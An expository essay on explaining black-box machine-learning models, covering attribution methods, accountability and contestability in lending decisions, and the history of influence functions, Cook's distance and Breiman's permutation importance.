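# Explaining black-box models: from influence functions in robust statistics to explanation in practice

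## What a black box is and who wants it explained

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis, bail or a job interview. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how the model gets from the facts of a case to its output, because the calculation is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining such outputs, drawing on statistics, game theory and the study of neural networks' internal workings. These methods are usually called explainable AI. One hope is that explanations will let people hold the maker or user of a model to account. Whether they do depends on what the explanation covers, who receives it and what that person can do next.

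### How a model comes about

A model is a function that takes facts about a case and returns a number or a label. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the example of a bank estimating the risk of lending to a new applicant. The bank has records of earlier applicants' income, age and home address, and of whether they repaid. These records are the training data. The bank's developers write a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer finds values for them that fit the records. If $x$ stands for an applicant's details and $\theta$ for the parameters, $f_\theta(x)$ is the estimated risk.

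To find good values, the computer needs a measure of how badly a given set of parameters does. That measure is the loss. A common choice takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to what an earlier borrower actually did, and charges $-\ln p$. Take a borrower who repaid. If the model put the chance of repayment at 90%, the charge is about 0.11; if it put the chance at 10%, the charge is about 2.30. The loss is the average charge over all $n$ borrowers,

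$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ records whether borrower $i$ repaid. Training is the search for parameters with a low loss. For a neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, the computer usually starts from random values, works out which small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. For gradient-boosted decision trees, a common kind of credit model, it adds one small tree of yes-or-no questions after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain.

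Developers choose the type of model, the training procedure and the data, but training sets the parameter values. Zednik traces both the strength and the trouble of machine learning to this. Training can find patterns that no programmer would have thought of, but the programmer may then have no idea what a given parameter contributes. Printing all the values helps little, because they interact in ways nobody can follow by eye. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "prediction opacity" for not understanding how a finished model reaches an output, and "learning opacity" for not understanding how training produced that model.

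### One refusal, three questions

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes Aisha, who applies for a mortgage for her first house. The bank's automated system turns her down because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. Suppose the system consists of several hundred boosted trees, and Aisha asks why she was turned down.

Aisha may want to know which training examples led to this, a question called training data attribution. Perhaps a cluster of earlier borrowers with records like hers defaulted, and without them the model would have scored her differently. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one borrower from the training data, training the model again and measuring how far her estimated risk moves. Repeating this for each of 100,000 earlier borrowers would mean training 100,000 more models, so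 researchers look for shortcuts.

More likely she wants to know which facts about her mattered. One can change her income, debts or length of credit history, separately or together, and see how the output changes. Methods that turn these comparisons into a score for each input are called feature attribution methods. They take the trained model as given and do not explain how training made debt-to-income ratio matter so much.

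The question may instead be about the computation, such as which branch of each tree Aisha's application went down and how the results added up to a refusal. For boosted trees, the bank could print every step, but that wouldn't help her understand the decision. For neural networks, even describing the steps usefully is a research problem, the subject of mechanistic interpretability.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, write all three questions in one notation. For a given output $f(x)$, each method scores the inputs, the training examples or the internal components. They argue that the techniques also overlap heavily. Researchers remove or alter a scored item and measure the effect, compute a gradient (how fast the output changes as that item changes), or approximate the complicated model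 with a simple linear one.

Only one branch of interpretability, the use of influence functions for training data attribution, descends from robust statistics, the study of how estimates hold up when some of the data are bad or the assumptions are wrong. Zhang and colleagues trace this branch to classical work on influential points in linear regression. The best-known feature attribution scores are based on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, while other feature attribution methods approximate the model locally with a simpler one. Mechanistic interpretability grew out of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. "Explainable AI" therefore covers answers to different questions, and a good answer to one can leave another unanswered.

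### Too complex, or kept secret

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" to mean a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The two often occur together, but anyone can download the parameters of some large neural networks that nobody can follow. A company can also keep a simple formula secret.

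Rudin's main case is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. A list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). A defendant who cannot see the formula will struggle to tell whether an error changed the score.

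The distinction matters for remedies because a court can order a company to hand over a formula, but it cannot make several hundred decision trees readable. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think the debate has focused too much on complexity and too little on deliberate secrecy. Companies and agencies usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that applicants will game the system. Both worries can be real, but they can also help a decision-maker hide a bad or biased system, so Cofone and Strandburg would not leave disclosure to the decision-maker.

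Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a model's complexity does not justify withholding information about it. A lender can disclose what data it trained the model on, its main design choices and its error rates for different groups. Outsiders can then learn, for example, that the model wrongly refuses one group twice as often as another, without following any of its decision trees. If the disparity is strong, Cofone and Strandburg would apply a rebuttable presumption that the lender must disclose more.

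A developer can also avoid the complexity by training an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read and follow. Examples include a short rule list and a scorecard that adds points for each fact about the applicant. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, also counts logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, but grants that the reader needs some expertise. Researchers have never agreed on exactly what "interpretable" means. Alternatively, the developer can keep the complex model and compute an account of its outputs afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation.

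Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, meaning that it cannot match what the model computes in every case. If it did, one could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation can also reproduce most of a model's predictions and be wrong about how the model makes them. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in US data. An explanation that used race could match most of its predictions even though the model does not use race. The objection is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with 5,000 dollars more income the bank would have approved this loan", can be exactly true of a black box.

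### Who is asking

Zednik borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, depending on what that person knows. So it makes little sense to ask whether a model is explained without saying to whom. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) divide the people around a machine-learning system into six roles. For a loan, the creator is the lender or outside firm that built the model. Customer-facing staff operate it, and senior staff set the rules for acting on its output. The applicant is the decision-subject. Earlier applicants are data-subjects, since the model learned from their records, perhaps without their knowledge. Examiners, such as a financial regulator, an ombudsman or an auditor, investigate the system from outside.

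Developers want to find and fix faults, so they need access to parameters, internal representations and training data. They can accept a rough tool as long as they know where it fails. Auditors test whether the system meets a standard, so they need evidence about many decisions, not just one. A regulator or a court also has to establish who was responsible, and for this *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) recommends audit trails. The person affected by a decision has different questions, such as whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, 2019).

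These needs can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality regulators and auditors require may conflict with the simplicity end users want. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear an applicant who understands the model well enough to game it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same tension in counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. It finds that they come closest to what a refused applicant can use, but are also the most useful to someone trying to game the model.

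According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), researchers often built explanation algorithms mainly to help developers and other researchers inspect models, and it is unclear how well these algorithms suit anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified explanations to Newtonian physics, which is useful to an engineer who knows where it becomes inaccurate. A layperson who is not told the limits of a simplified explanation may take it for a description of the whole model.

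### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about European government, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted conditions one could check for, whereas people often use the word as a synonym for openness or good behaviour. The consequences need not be fines, since an ombudsman without formal powers can still secure redress, but some consequence must be possible, or the actor is merely supplying information. Bovens also denies that transparency is enough, because publishing a document does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

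The definition has carried over to AI with little change. *LAAF* (2026) adopts it for applications built on language models and treats accountability as broader than interpretability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, belong in the forum. Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites Magna Carta, which in 1215 let English barons bring complaints to the king and back them with force. Kun says that there is no accountability without a sanction, and that the process should lead to changes in the AI system.

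In Aisha's case the actor is the bank, because a collection of decision trees cannot justify its conduct or pay compensation. Aisha can ask questions, but she needs an ombudsman, a regulator or a court to impose consequences. A list of the inputs that counted against her meets part of one condition, because it explains something about the output but does not justify the bank's decision to rely on it.

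### True explanations with nothing to contest

An explanation could still help Aisha get a hearing. Wachter and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), argued that people who learn the reasons for a decision can judge whether those reasons were legitimate and contest the decision if they were not. Huang and Grote examine how often this would work. They distinguish contesting a past decision from recourse, which means finding out how to get a better decision next time. To contest a decision, a person needs information that shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

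Suppose Aisha's ratio is wrong because of a clerical mistake or an outdated record. The bank tells her, truthfully, that a larger deposit would have secured the mortgage. This counterfactual explanation is correct but gives her no hint of the mistake. If the bank had told her what ratio it would have accepted, she could have calculated her own and noticed that it was already below the limit, but nothing ensures that she gets this explanation instead of the one about the deposit. Training data attribution could correctly identify earlier borrowers with high ratios who defaulted, and a trace of the computation would show every tree working properly on a false number, but neither would reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote propose asking applicants to confirm that the bank's record is right, which doesn't require explaining the model.

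Discrimination is harder to detect. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, and would also have accepted if he were white. Both explanations are true, but only the one about race gives him grounds for a complaint, so an employer who chooses which one to send can avoid a complaint without lying. Testing one attribute at a time may also miss discrimination, because a model can reject a woman of colour, still reject her if only her race or only her sex is changed, and accept her if both are changed. With $k$ protected attributes there are $2^k - 1$ combinations to test, which is 31 for five attributes.

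Credit models are a less obvious example. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a feature attribution for a credit model ranked previous default sixteenth out of seventeen inputs, although previous defaults affected the outcome through another input, the loan grade. A refusal notice based on this attribution would omit previous defaults, so it could be misleading about the decision even if it described the model accurately. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the leading reason for a low score can change when the analyst compares the applicant with a different group of borrowers, even though the applicant's record and the model stay the same. An applicant who disputes the stated reason may be disputing the lender's choice of comparison group without knowing that the lender made one.

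Górski objects that a technical explanation describes how the system arrived at a result, while a consumer needs a justification, meaning reasons grounded in legal and social norms for thinking the result right. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) likewise warns that counterfactual explanations are unlikely to contain enough information for a challenge in court. Huang and Grote propose improving counterfactual explanations by letting applicants ask the model their own "what if" questions, with a case worker to help choose them, because few people know which question would expose a mistake. The number of questions has to be limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. Case workers also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much should be spent on a right to explanation.

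## 1964 to 1982: How robust statistics measured the effect of one data point

Leave-one-out retraining has a forerunner in statistics. By the 1950s statisticians were deleting single observations and recalculating averages and other simple estimates. Over the next three decades they worked out how to predict the effect of a deletion without repeating the calculation. They did this because they worried that a few bad observations could ruin an estimate without the person who computed it noticing, not because they had a decision to explain.

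The mean of the five measurements 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36 is 10, twice the second-largest value. Their median, the middle value in order of size, is 4. The mean is the same whether somebody typed 36 instead of 3.6, an instrument failed, or 36 is correct and is the most interesting number in the set.

### Huber's compromise between the mean and the median

If data follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution exactly, the mean is the most precise estimate of the centre among those that are right on average. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed that some standard methods do much worse when the distribution is slightly off normal. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) traces robust statistics to Tukey, Peter Huber and Frank Hampel, and mentions a related question from Joseph Hodges about "tolerance to extreme values".

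Huber was a Swiss mathematician who had written a thesis in pure mathematics and then decided to go into statistics. According to Buja and Künsch (2008), in *A Conversation with Peter Huber*, he wrote his most famous paper as a postdoc at Berkeley between 1961 and 1963. That paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1964), assumes that most of the data are normal and the rest could be almost anything:

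$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi + \varepsilon H.$$

$\Phi$ is the normal distribution, $\varepsilon$ is the contaminated share, perhaps 5%, and $H$ is the unknown distribution of the contamination. Huber's main result requires $H$ to be symmetric around the same centre as $\Phi$. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Hampel (1992) credits Huber with the first comprehensive mathematical definition of an approximately valid model and says the 1964 paper founded the field.

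Huber's estimate lies between the mean and the median. The mean is the number $t$ that makes the sum of squared distances to the data as small as possible, and the median does the same for plain distances. Huber squared the small distances and let the penalty grow only in a straight line beyond a cutoff $k$. The estimate is then the $t$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_k(x_i - t) = 0, \qquad \psi_k(u) = \max(-k, \min(k, u)).$$

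With $k=3$, the five measurements give $t = 4.25$. The 36 counts as if it were 7.25, which is 3 above the estimate, so replacing it with 3,600 would not change the estimate. A very large $k$ gives the mean, and a $k$ close to zero gives the median.

To see what the compromise buys, suppose that the good data have a standard deviation of 1, and compare clean data with data in which one observation in ten comes from a normal distribution three times as wide. For large samples of size $n$, the variances of the three estimates are:

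| Estimate | Clean data | 10% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1.00/n$ | $1.80/n$ |
| Median | $1.57/n$ | $1.80/n$ |
| Huber, $k=1.5$ | $1.04/n$ | $1.30/n$ |

On clean data, the median needs 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision. Huber's estimate needs only 4% more, and it performs much better than either on contaminated data. Huber also proved that for each $\varepsilon$ there is a $k$ that gives the smallest possible variance under the worst $H$. A $k$ of 1.5 corresponds to contamination of about 4%.

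### The influence function

Hampel wanted to know how an estimate responds to a single data point at any given value. In his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, he developed the influence curve to measure this, and he published it in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974). The abstract describes the paper's subject as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". Statisticians now usually call the curve the "influence function".

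An estimator, in this treatment, is a function $T$ that takes a whole distribution $F$ and returns a number. Let $\delta_x$ be the distribution with all its weight on the single value $x$. Mix a small share $\varepsilon$ of it into $F$, see how far the estimate moves, divide by $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

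The result is the rate at which the estimate changes as a data point at $x$ gains weight.

For the mean, write $\mu$ for the mean of $F$. The mean of the mixture is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon x = \mu + \varepsilon(x-\mu)$, so

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = x - \mu.$$

A point twice as far from the centre has twice the influence on the mean, so a point far enough away can move the mean by any amount.

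The median takes one more step. Let $m$ be the median of $F$ and suppose that $x$ lies above it. The mixture's median, $m_\varepsilon$, has half of the total weight below it, and the added point does not belong to that half, so $(1-\varepsilon)F(m_\varepsilon) = \tfrac12$, where $F(m_\varepsilon)$ is the share of the original distribution below $m_\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ this means $F(m_\varepsilon) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$. Near $m$, that share grows at the rate $f(m)$, the height of the density curve at the median, so $F(m_\varepsilon) \approx \tfrac12 + f(m)(m_\varepsilon - m)$. Setting the two expressions equal gives $m_\varepsilon - m \approx \varepsilon/(2f(m))$. The same argument with the sign reversed covers points below the median, and

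$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x-m)}{2f(m)}.$$

A new point's effect on the median depends only on which side of the median it falls. Adding a value of 36 raises the median no more than adding a value of 5.

Hampel summarised the curve by its largest absolute value, the gross-error sensitivity

$$\gamma^* = \sup_x |\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F)|,$$

which is the most damage per unit of weight that a small contamination can do, wherever it lands. For a standard normal distribution it is infinite for the mean, about 1.25 for the median and about 1.73 for Huber's estimate with $k=1.5$.

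A derivative describes small changes, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a quarter of the data are wrong. Hampel introduced the breakdown point for that purpose. It is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to the mean, whether the sample has five values or a million, so the mean's breakdown point is zero in large samples. Moving the median of five values that far requires corrupting three of them. The median's breakdown point in large samples is 50%, the highest possible for any sensible estimate of a centre, because beyond that share the bad data could be mistaken for the good data.

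The 10% trimmed mean, which discards the lowest and highest tenth of the values and averages the rest, has a bounded influence function but breaks down at 10% contamination. Two outliers have little effect on it in the astronomer Simon Newcomb's 66 nineteenth-century measurements of the speed of light, which are travel times recorded as differences from 24,800 billionths of a second. Removing these outliers, the two lowest values, raises the mean from 26.2 to 27.75 but the trimmed mean only from 27.43 to 27.67. If the lowest value, −44, had been −1,000, the mean would have dropped to 11.7 and the trimmed mean would have stayed at 27.43.

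### Deleting a point and lowering its weight

Statisticians already had a cruder way to study single observations, called the jackknife. Maurice Quenouille proposed it in 1949, and Tukey developed and named it in 1958. Statisticians leave out each observation in turn, recompute the estimate, and use the spread of the results to assess the uncertainty of the original estimate. Huber's *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics* listed the influence curve and the jackknife together as basic heuristic tools for assessing estimates.

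Also in 1972, Louis Jaeckel described the infinitesimal jackknife in a Bell Laboratories memorandum. Instead of deleting each observation, it lowers the observation's weight by a tiny amount and takes the derivative. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) traces the derivation back through Jaeckel to Richard von Mises in 1947. It also reports that the method is identical to two others developed for different purposes: Hampel's influence curves and the delta method, a calculus rule for approximating standard errors. The infinitesimal jackknife gets the derivatives for all observations from one fit, whereas the ordinary jackknife needs a new calculation for each.

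The shortcut can be checked on the five measurements 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36, whose mean is 10. The influence of 36 on the mean is $36 - 10 = 26$. Each point carries a fifth of the weight, so the predicted change from dropping 36 is $-26/5 = -5.2$. The mean actually falls to 3.5, a change of −6.5.

The prediction falls short because the rate changes along the way. If 36 has weight $w$ and each of the others has weight 1, the mean is

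$$\frac{14 + 36w}{4 + w}.$$

At $w=1$, the mean changes at a rate of 5.2 per unit of weight. As $w$ falls, the total weight shrinks, so each further cut changes the mean more, and the rate reaches about 8.1 at $w=0$. The influence function applies the starting rate all the way down. With $n$ observations, the true change in the mean is $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted change, a factor of 1.25 for five points and practically 1 for 100,000.

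Removing 36 moves the median only from 4 to 3.5, but the shortcut fails on it in a different way. As long as 36 keeps any weight, even a thousandth of its original weight, the median stays at exactly 4. The derivative is therefore zero, and the whole change happens in a jump when the weight reaches zero. Hampel's formula for the median relied on a smooth distribution with a density at $m$, which five separate numbers don't have. Predicting the effect of a deletion from a derivative requires an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights.

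Jaeckel wanted to measure uncertainty. For a smooth estimate, the variance is roughly the average squared influence divided by $n$. (The 1.57 for the median in the table above is $1.25^2$, up to rounding.) For the mean of the five measurements, the squared influences are 64, 49, 36, 25 and 676. Their sum is 850, and dividing it by $5^2$ gives a variance of 34 and a standard error of about 5.8. The ordinary jackknife gives a standard error of 6.5. With either method, the measurement 36 accounts for almost 80% of the variance.

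### Leverage and Cook's distance

An odd value in a list is easy to see, but in regression, which fits a line or its equivalent in more dimensions, an observation can determine the fit and still look ordinary by the usual checks.

The first four of the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (10,0) lie on a line with slope 1. Least squares, the standard method, fits the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. For all five points, that line is $\hat y = 2.8 - 0.2x$, so adding the fifth point changes the slope from 1 to −0.2.

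Analysts usually checked the residuals, the vertical distances between the points and the line. The residual of (10,0) is −0.8, smaller in size than those of (1,1) and (4,4). An analyst looking for the largest residual would pick (4,4), even though it fits perfectly with its neighbours.

The point at $x=10$ has a small residual because the line passes close to it wherever it is. Leverage measures this. The leverage $h_i$ of point $i$ is the amount by which the line moves at that point's position when its $y$ value rises by one. For a straight line it depends only on the $x$ values:

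$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}.$$

The mean $\bar x$ is 4, so the last point's leverage is $\tfrac15 + \tfrac{36}{50} = 0.92$. If its $y$ value rose by 1, the fitted line at $x=10$ would rise by 0.92. The line through the other four points predicts a $y$ of 10 there, 10 units above the observed 0. Including the last point in the fit moves the line 92% of the way to that point, leaving a residual of 0.8.

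Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a single number that takes both residual and leverage into account. Let $\hat\beta$ be the fitted coefficients (the intercept and slope, in this example) and $\hat\beta_{(-i)}$ the coefficients without point $i$. Let $X$ be the table of inputs, with a column of ones for the intercept, $p$ the number of coefficients and $s^2$ the estimated variance of the errors. Cook's distance is

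$$D_i = \frac{(\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta)^\top X^\top X\,(\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta)}{p\,s^2} = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the studentized residual, the residual divided by its own standard error. The first expression seems to require a new regression for every point. The second needs only the original fit, which mattered a good deal on the computers of 1977.

| Point | Leverage | Residual | Cook's distance |
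|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.38 | −1.6 | 0.47 |
| (2,2) | 0.28 | −0.4 | 0.02 |
| (3,3) | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| (4,4) | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| (10,0) | 0.92 | −0.8 | 17.25 |

Cook tied the scale to confidence regions, the sets of coefficients compatible with the data at a stated level. Cook thought there might be cause for concern if deleting a point moved the estimate to the edge of the 50% region, and that in an uncomplicated analysis the estimate would stay well inside the 10% region whichever point was deleted. Deleting (10,0) moves the estimate to the edge of the 98% region.

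Points with different combinations of residual and leverage can have the same Cook's distance. Cook invented four points with studentized residuals of 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.2 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and all four have the same influence on the fit. A test for outliers could reject the last two but would not reject the first two, so the analyst would have to look at the inputs to find out why those two matter.

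Cook also adapted the measure to a single prediction. For the five points, the predicted $y$ at $x=5$ is 1.8 with the last point and 5 without it. Comparing the two is already a form of training data attribution, though Cook used it mainly to save work. On the measure's scale, a point affects the prediction at its own position at least as much as any other, so if that effect is negligible, the analyst doesn't need to check the others.

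The exact change in the coefficients shows where the influence function goes wrong in regression:

$$\hat\beta_{(-i)} - \hat\beta = -\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i\, e_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the point's row of inputs and $e_i$ its residual. The influence-function estimate is the same expression without the denominator. For (10,0) it predicts that the slope will rise by 0.096 when the point goes, and the slope actually rises by 1.2, which is 12.5 times as much. So the estimate is worst for the points with the most leverage, which are often the ones an analyst most needs to know about. The mean fits the same pattern, since each of five measurements has a leverage of one fifth, and $5.2/(1-0.2)$ is 6.5.

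Leverages always add up to the number of coefficients, so their average is $p/n$. With 20 coefficients and 100,000 borrowers, the average is 0.0002, so the correction is too small to matter for a typical borrower. If a linear model has as many coefficients as data points, it can fit every point exactly, so every leverage is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The version researchers applied to neural networks in 2017 also leaves out the denominator.

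### Sixteen years and thirteen batches of cement

Cook tried the measure on two datasets familiar to statisticians. One, from James Longley, has 16 annual observations relating six economic variables to US employment from 1947 to 1962. Cook's distance is largest for 1951, at 0.61, whereas the two older measures, the studentized residual and leverage, are largest for 1956 and 1962 respectively. Cook calculated that dropping 1951 moves the estimates to the edge of the 35% region. He noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War but did not investigate further.

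The other dataset, from Anders Hald, records the heat that 13 batches of cement gave off as they hardened, with four ingredients as inputs. Removing the most influential batch moves the estimates only to the edge of the 10% region, and Cook called these data well behaved.

In a data set of 13 or 16 rows, an analyst can look up every suspicious row. Cook wanted regression programs to print the studentized residual, variance ratio and distance beside each row, and a person could read a printout that short in a minute.

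Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, extended the approach to groups of cases, with an example from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. They then brought the subject together in a book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982). Groups matter because influential points can hide one another. If a second copy of (10,0) is added to the five points above, the slope becomes −0.25, and deleting either copy changes it only to −0.2. Each copy has a Cook's distance of 0.07, compared with 17 for the single point before, so someone checking only single-point distances would see no problem. Deleting both copies brings the slope back to 1.

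Testing every group soon becomes impractical. Sixteen observations contain 120 pairs and 560 triples, and 100,000 borrowers contain about five billion pairs. If a cluster of similar defaulters caused Aisha's refusal, the bank could report truthfully that no single defaulter made much difference.

### Limiting influence and reporting it

Huber and Hampel wanted to choose, before seeing the data, an estimator whose result no small group of observations could change much. They treated a large influence as a defect in the method and changed the method to fix it. Cook and Weisberg kept least squares and gave the analyst a list of the observations on which the fit depended most. They wrote that the fitted model may reflect "unusual features of those cases" more accurately than the overall relationships between the variables, and that the analyst should find such cases and decide how useful they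 are.

The two aims have different mathematical requirements. Cook (1986) wrote that the influence curve had been valuable for constructing robust estimators but might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics. The curve relies on a function of the true distribution behind the data, but an analyst with 16 years of employment figures wants to know about those 16 years.

Machine-learning researchers later began reporting the influence of training data. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), which estimates the effect of removing groups of training examples, cites work by Jaeckel and by Cook and Weisberg as forerunners.

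An influential observation may still be correct. If (10,0) is a typing error, the analyst should correct it, but if it is accurate, the relationship may turn downwards somewhere between 4 and 10, and deleting the point would remove the only evidence of that. A large Cook's distance is a reason to collect more measurements in that gap, which would settle the question. Robust methods can discount accurate observations because they limit the influence of every distant value.

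The analyst who fitted the model also read these diagnostics, and could check a record, collect more data or fit the line again. The data points were things such as the year 1951 or a batch of cement, so nobody was refused a mortgage because of them. In Bovens's terms, there was an actor but no forum, because no outsider was entitled to see the three columns. An analyst who preferred the falling line could publish a slope of −0.2 without reporting that it was 1 when the last point was left out.

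## 2001 to 2017: Measuring which inputs drive a prediction

Cook's printout showed an analyst which rows of a dataset a regression depended on. Refused applicants are more likely to ask about the columns, which hold the facts recorded about them. Between 2001 and 2017, researchers developed several ways to answer such questions, drawing on game theory and function approximation (using a simple function to approximate a complicated one) rather than robust statistics. The last of these methods, counterfactual explanation, also drew on analytic philosophy.

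### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. The first assumes a specific model of how the data arose, such as a linear equation plus random noise, then estimates the coefficients and draws conclusions from them. He put 98% of statisticians in this group. The other 2%, along with many people outside statistics, treat how the data arose as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases.

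Breiman had come to the second view during thirteen years as a consultant. He objected that conclusions drawn from a fitted equation are about the equation, and may be false if the equation is a poor copy of nature. Standard tests gave little protection against this. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, they did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He also recalled a study of faculty pay that fitted a linear regression with gender and 25 other variables. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of sex discrimination without asking whether a linear equation suited the data.

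Breiman's own preferred method was the random forest, which grows many decision trees, each built with some randomness, and combines their predictions by majority vote. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on each of ten datasets. For recognising printed letters, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4%. But nobody can follow how a hundred trees produce a prediction, so Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He gave single trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability.

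Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and illustrated the grade with an example. He had grown a tree to find out why criminal cases in Colorado took so long to reach sentencing, and showed it to the state's judges. One branch separated out a district with longer delays. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had known those people were dragging their feet. The judges could read the tree and knew whom to question, although the branch showed only that cases there took longer, not why.

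Breiman still recommended aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. He argued that a model that predicts badly has probably missed how the inputs relate to the outcome, so it doesn't help much that the model is easy to understand.

### Many good models, different stories

Many different models often have about the same error. Breiman named this situation after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a violent incident but tell very different stories about it. With 30 possible inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. He illustrated this with three equations that use fourteen different inputs between them, with only one input appearing twice.

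More complicated models behave the same way. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. By randomly removing 2% or 3% of the training data, he could also get a quite different decision tree that predicted almost as well.

For Aisha, the mortgage applicant, this means an accurate explanation of the bank's model may reveal little about her. Two models can have the same error rate but be wrong about different people, so an equally accurate model might have approved her based on information that the bank's model doesn't use.

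### Permutation importance

To get information out of a forest, Breiman measured how much worse it predicts when one input becomes useless. Take the cases that a tree did not use in training, shuffle the values of that input among them, and run them through the tree again. Every case keeps its other values but now has somebody else's value for the shuffled one. The importance of input $j$ is the increase in error,

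$$I_j = \mathrm{error}(\text{with } x_j \text{ shuffled}) - \mathrm{error}(\text{with the true } x_j),$$

which Breiman expressed as a percentage of the original error.

His main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 inputs for each.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, inputs 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
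| Random forest, all inputs | 12.3% |
| Random forest, input 12 or input 17 alone | 14.3% |

The logistic regression's coefficients indicated that inputs 7 and 11 were the most important, but a logistic regression using only those two did worse than predicting survival for everyone. Permutation importance identified inputs 12 and 17 as important in the forest. Either one alone gave most of the forest's accuracy, and using both did no better because they are highly correlated.

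Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had earlier drawn 500 random resamples of the patients and selected the important inputs afresh in each. None of the four inputs from the original analysis was selected in more than 60% of the resamples, so Diaconis and Efron advised against taking those inputs too seriously. Breiman argued that correlation had hidden the importance of inputs 12 and 17, because the two stand in for each other and a procedure that selects one tends to drop the other.

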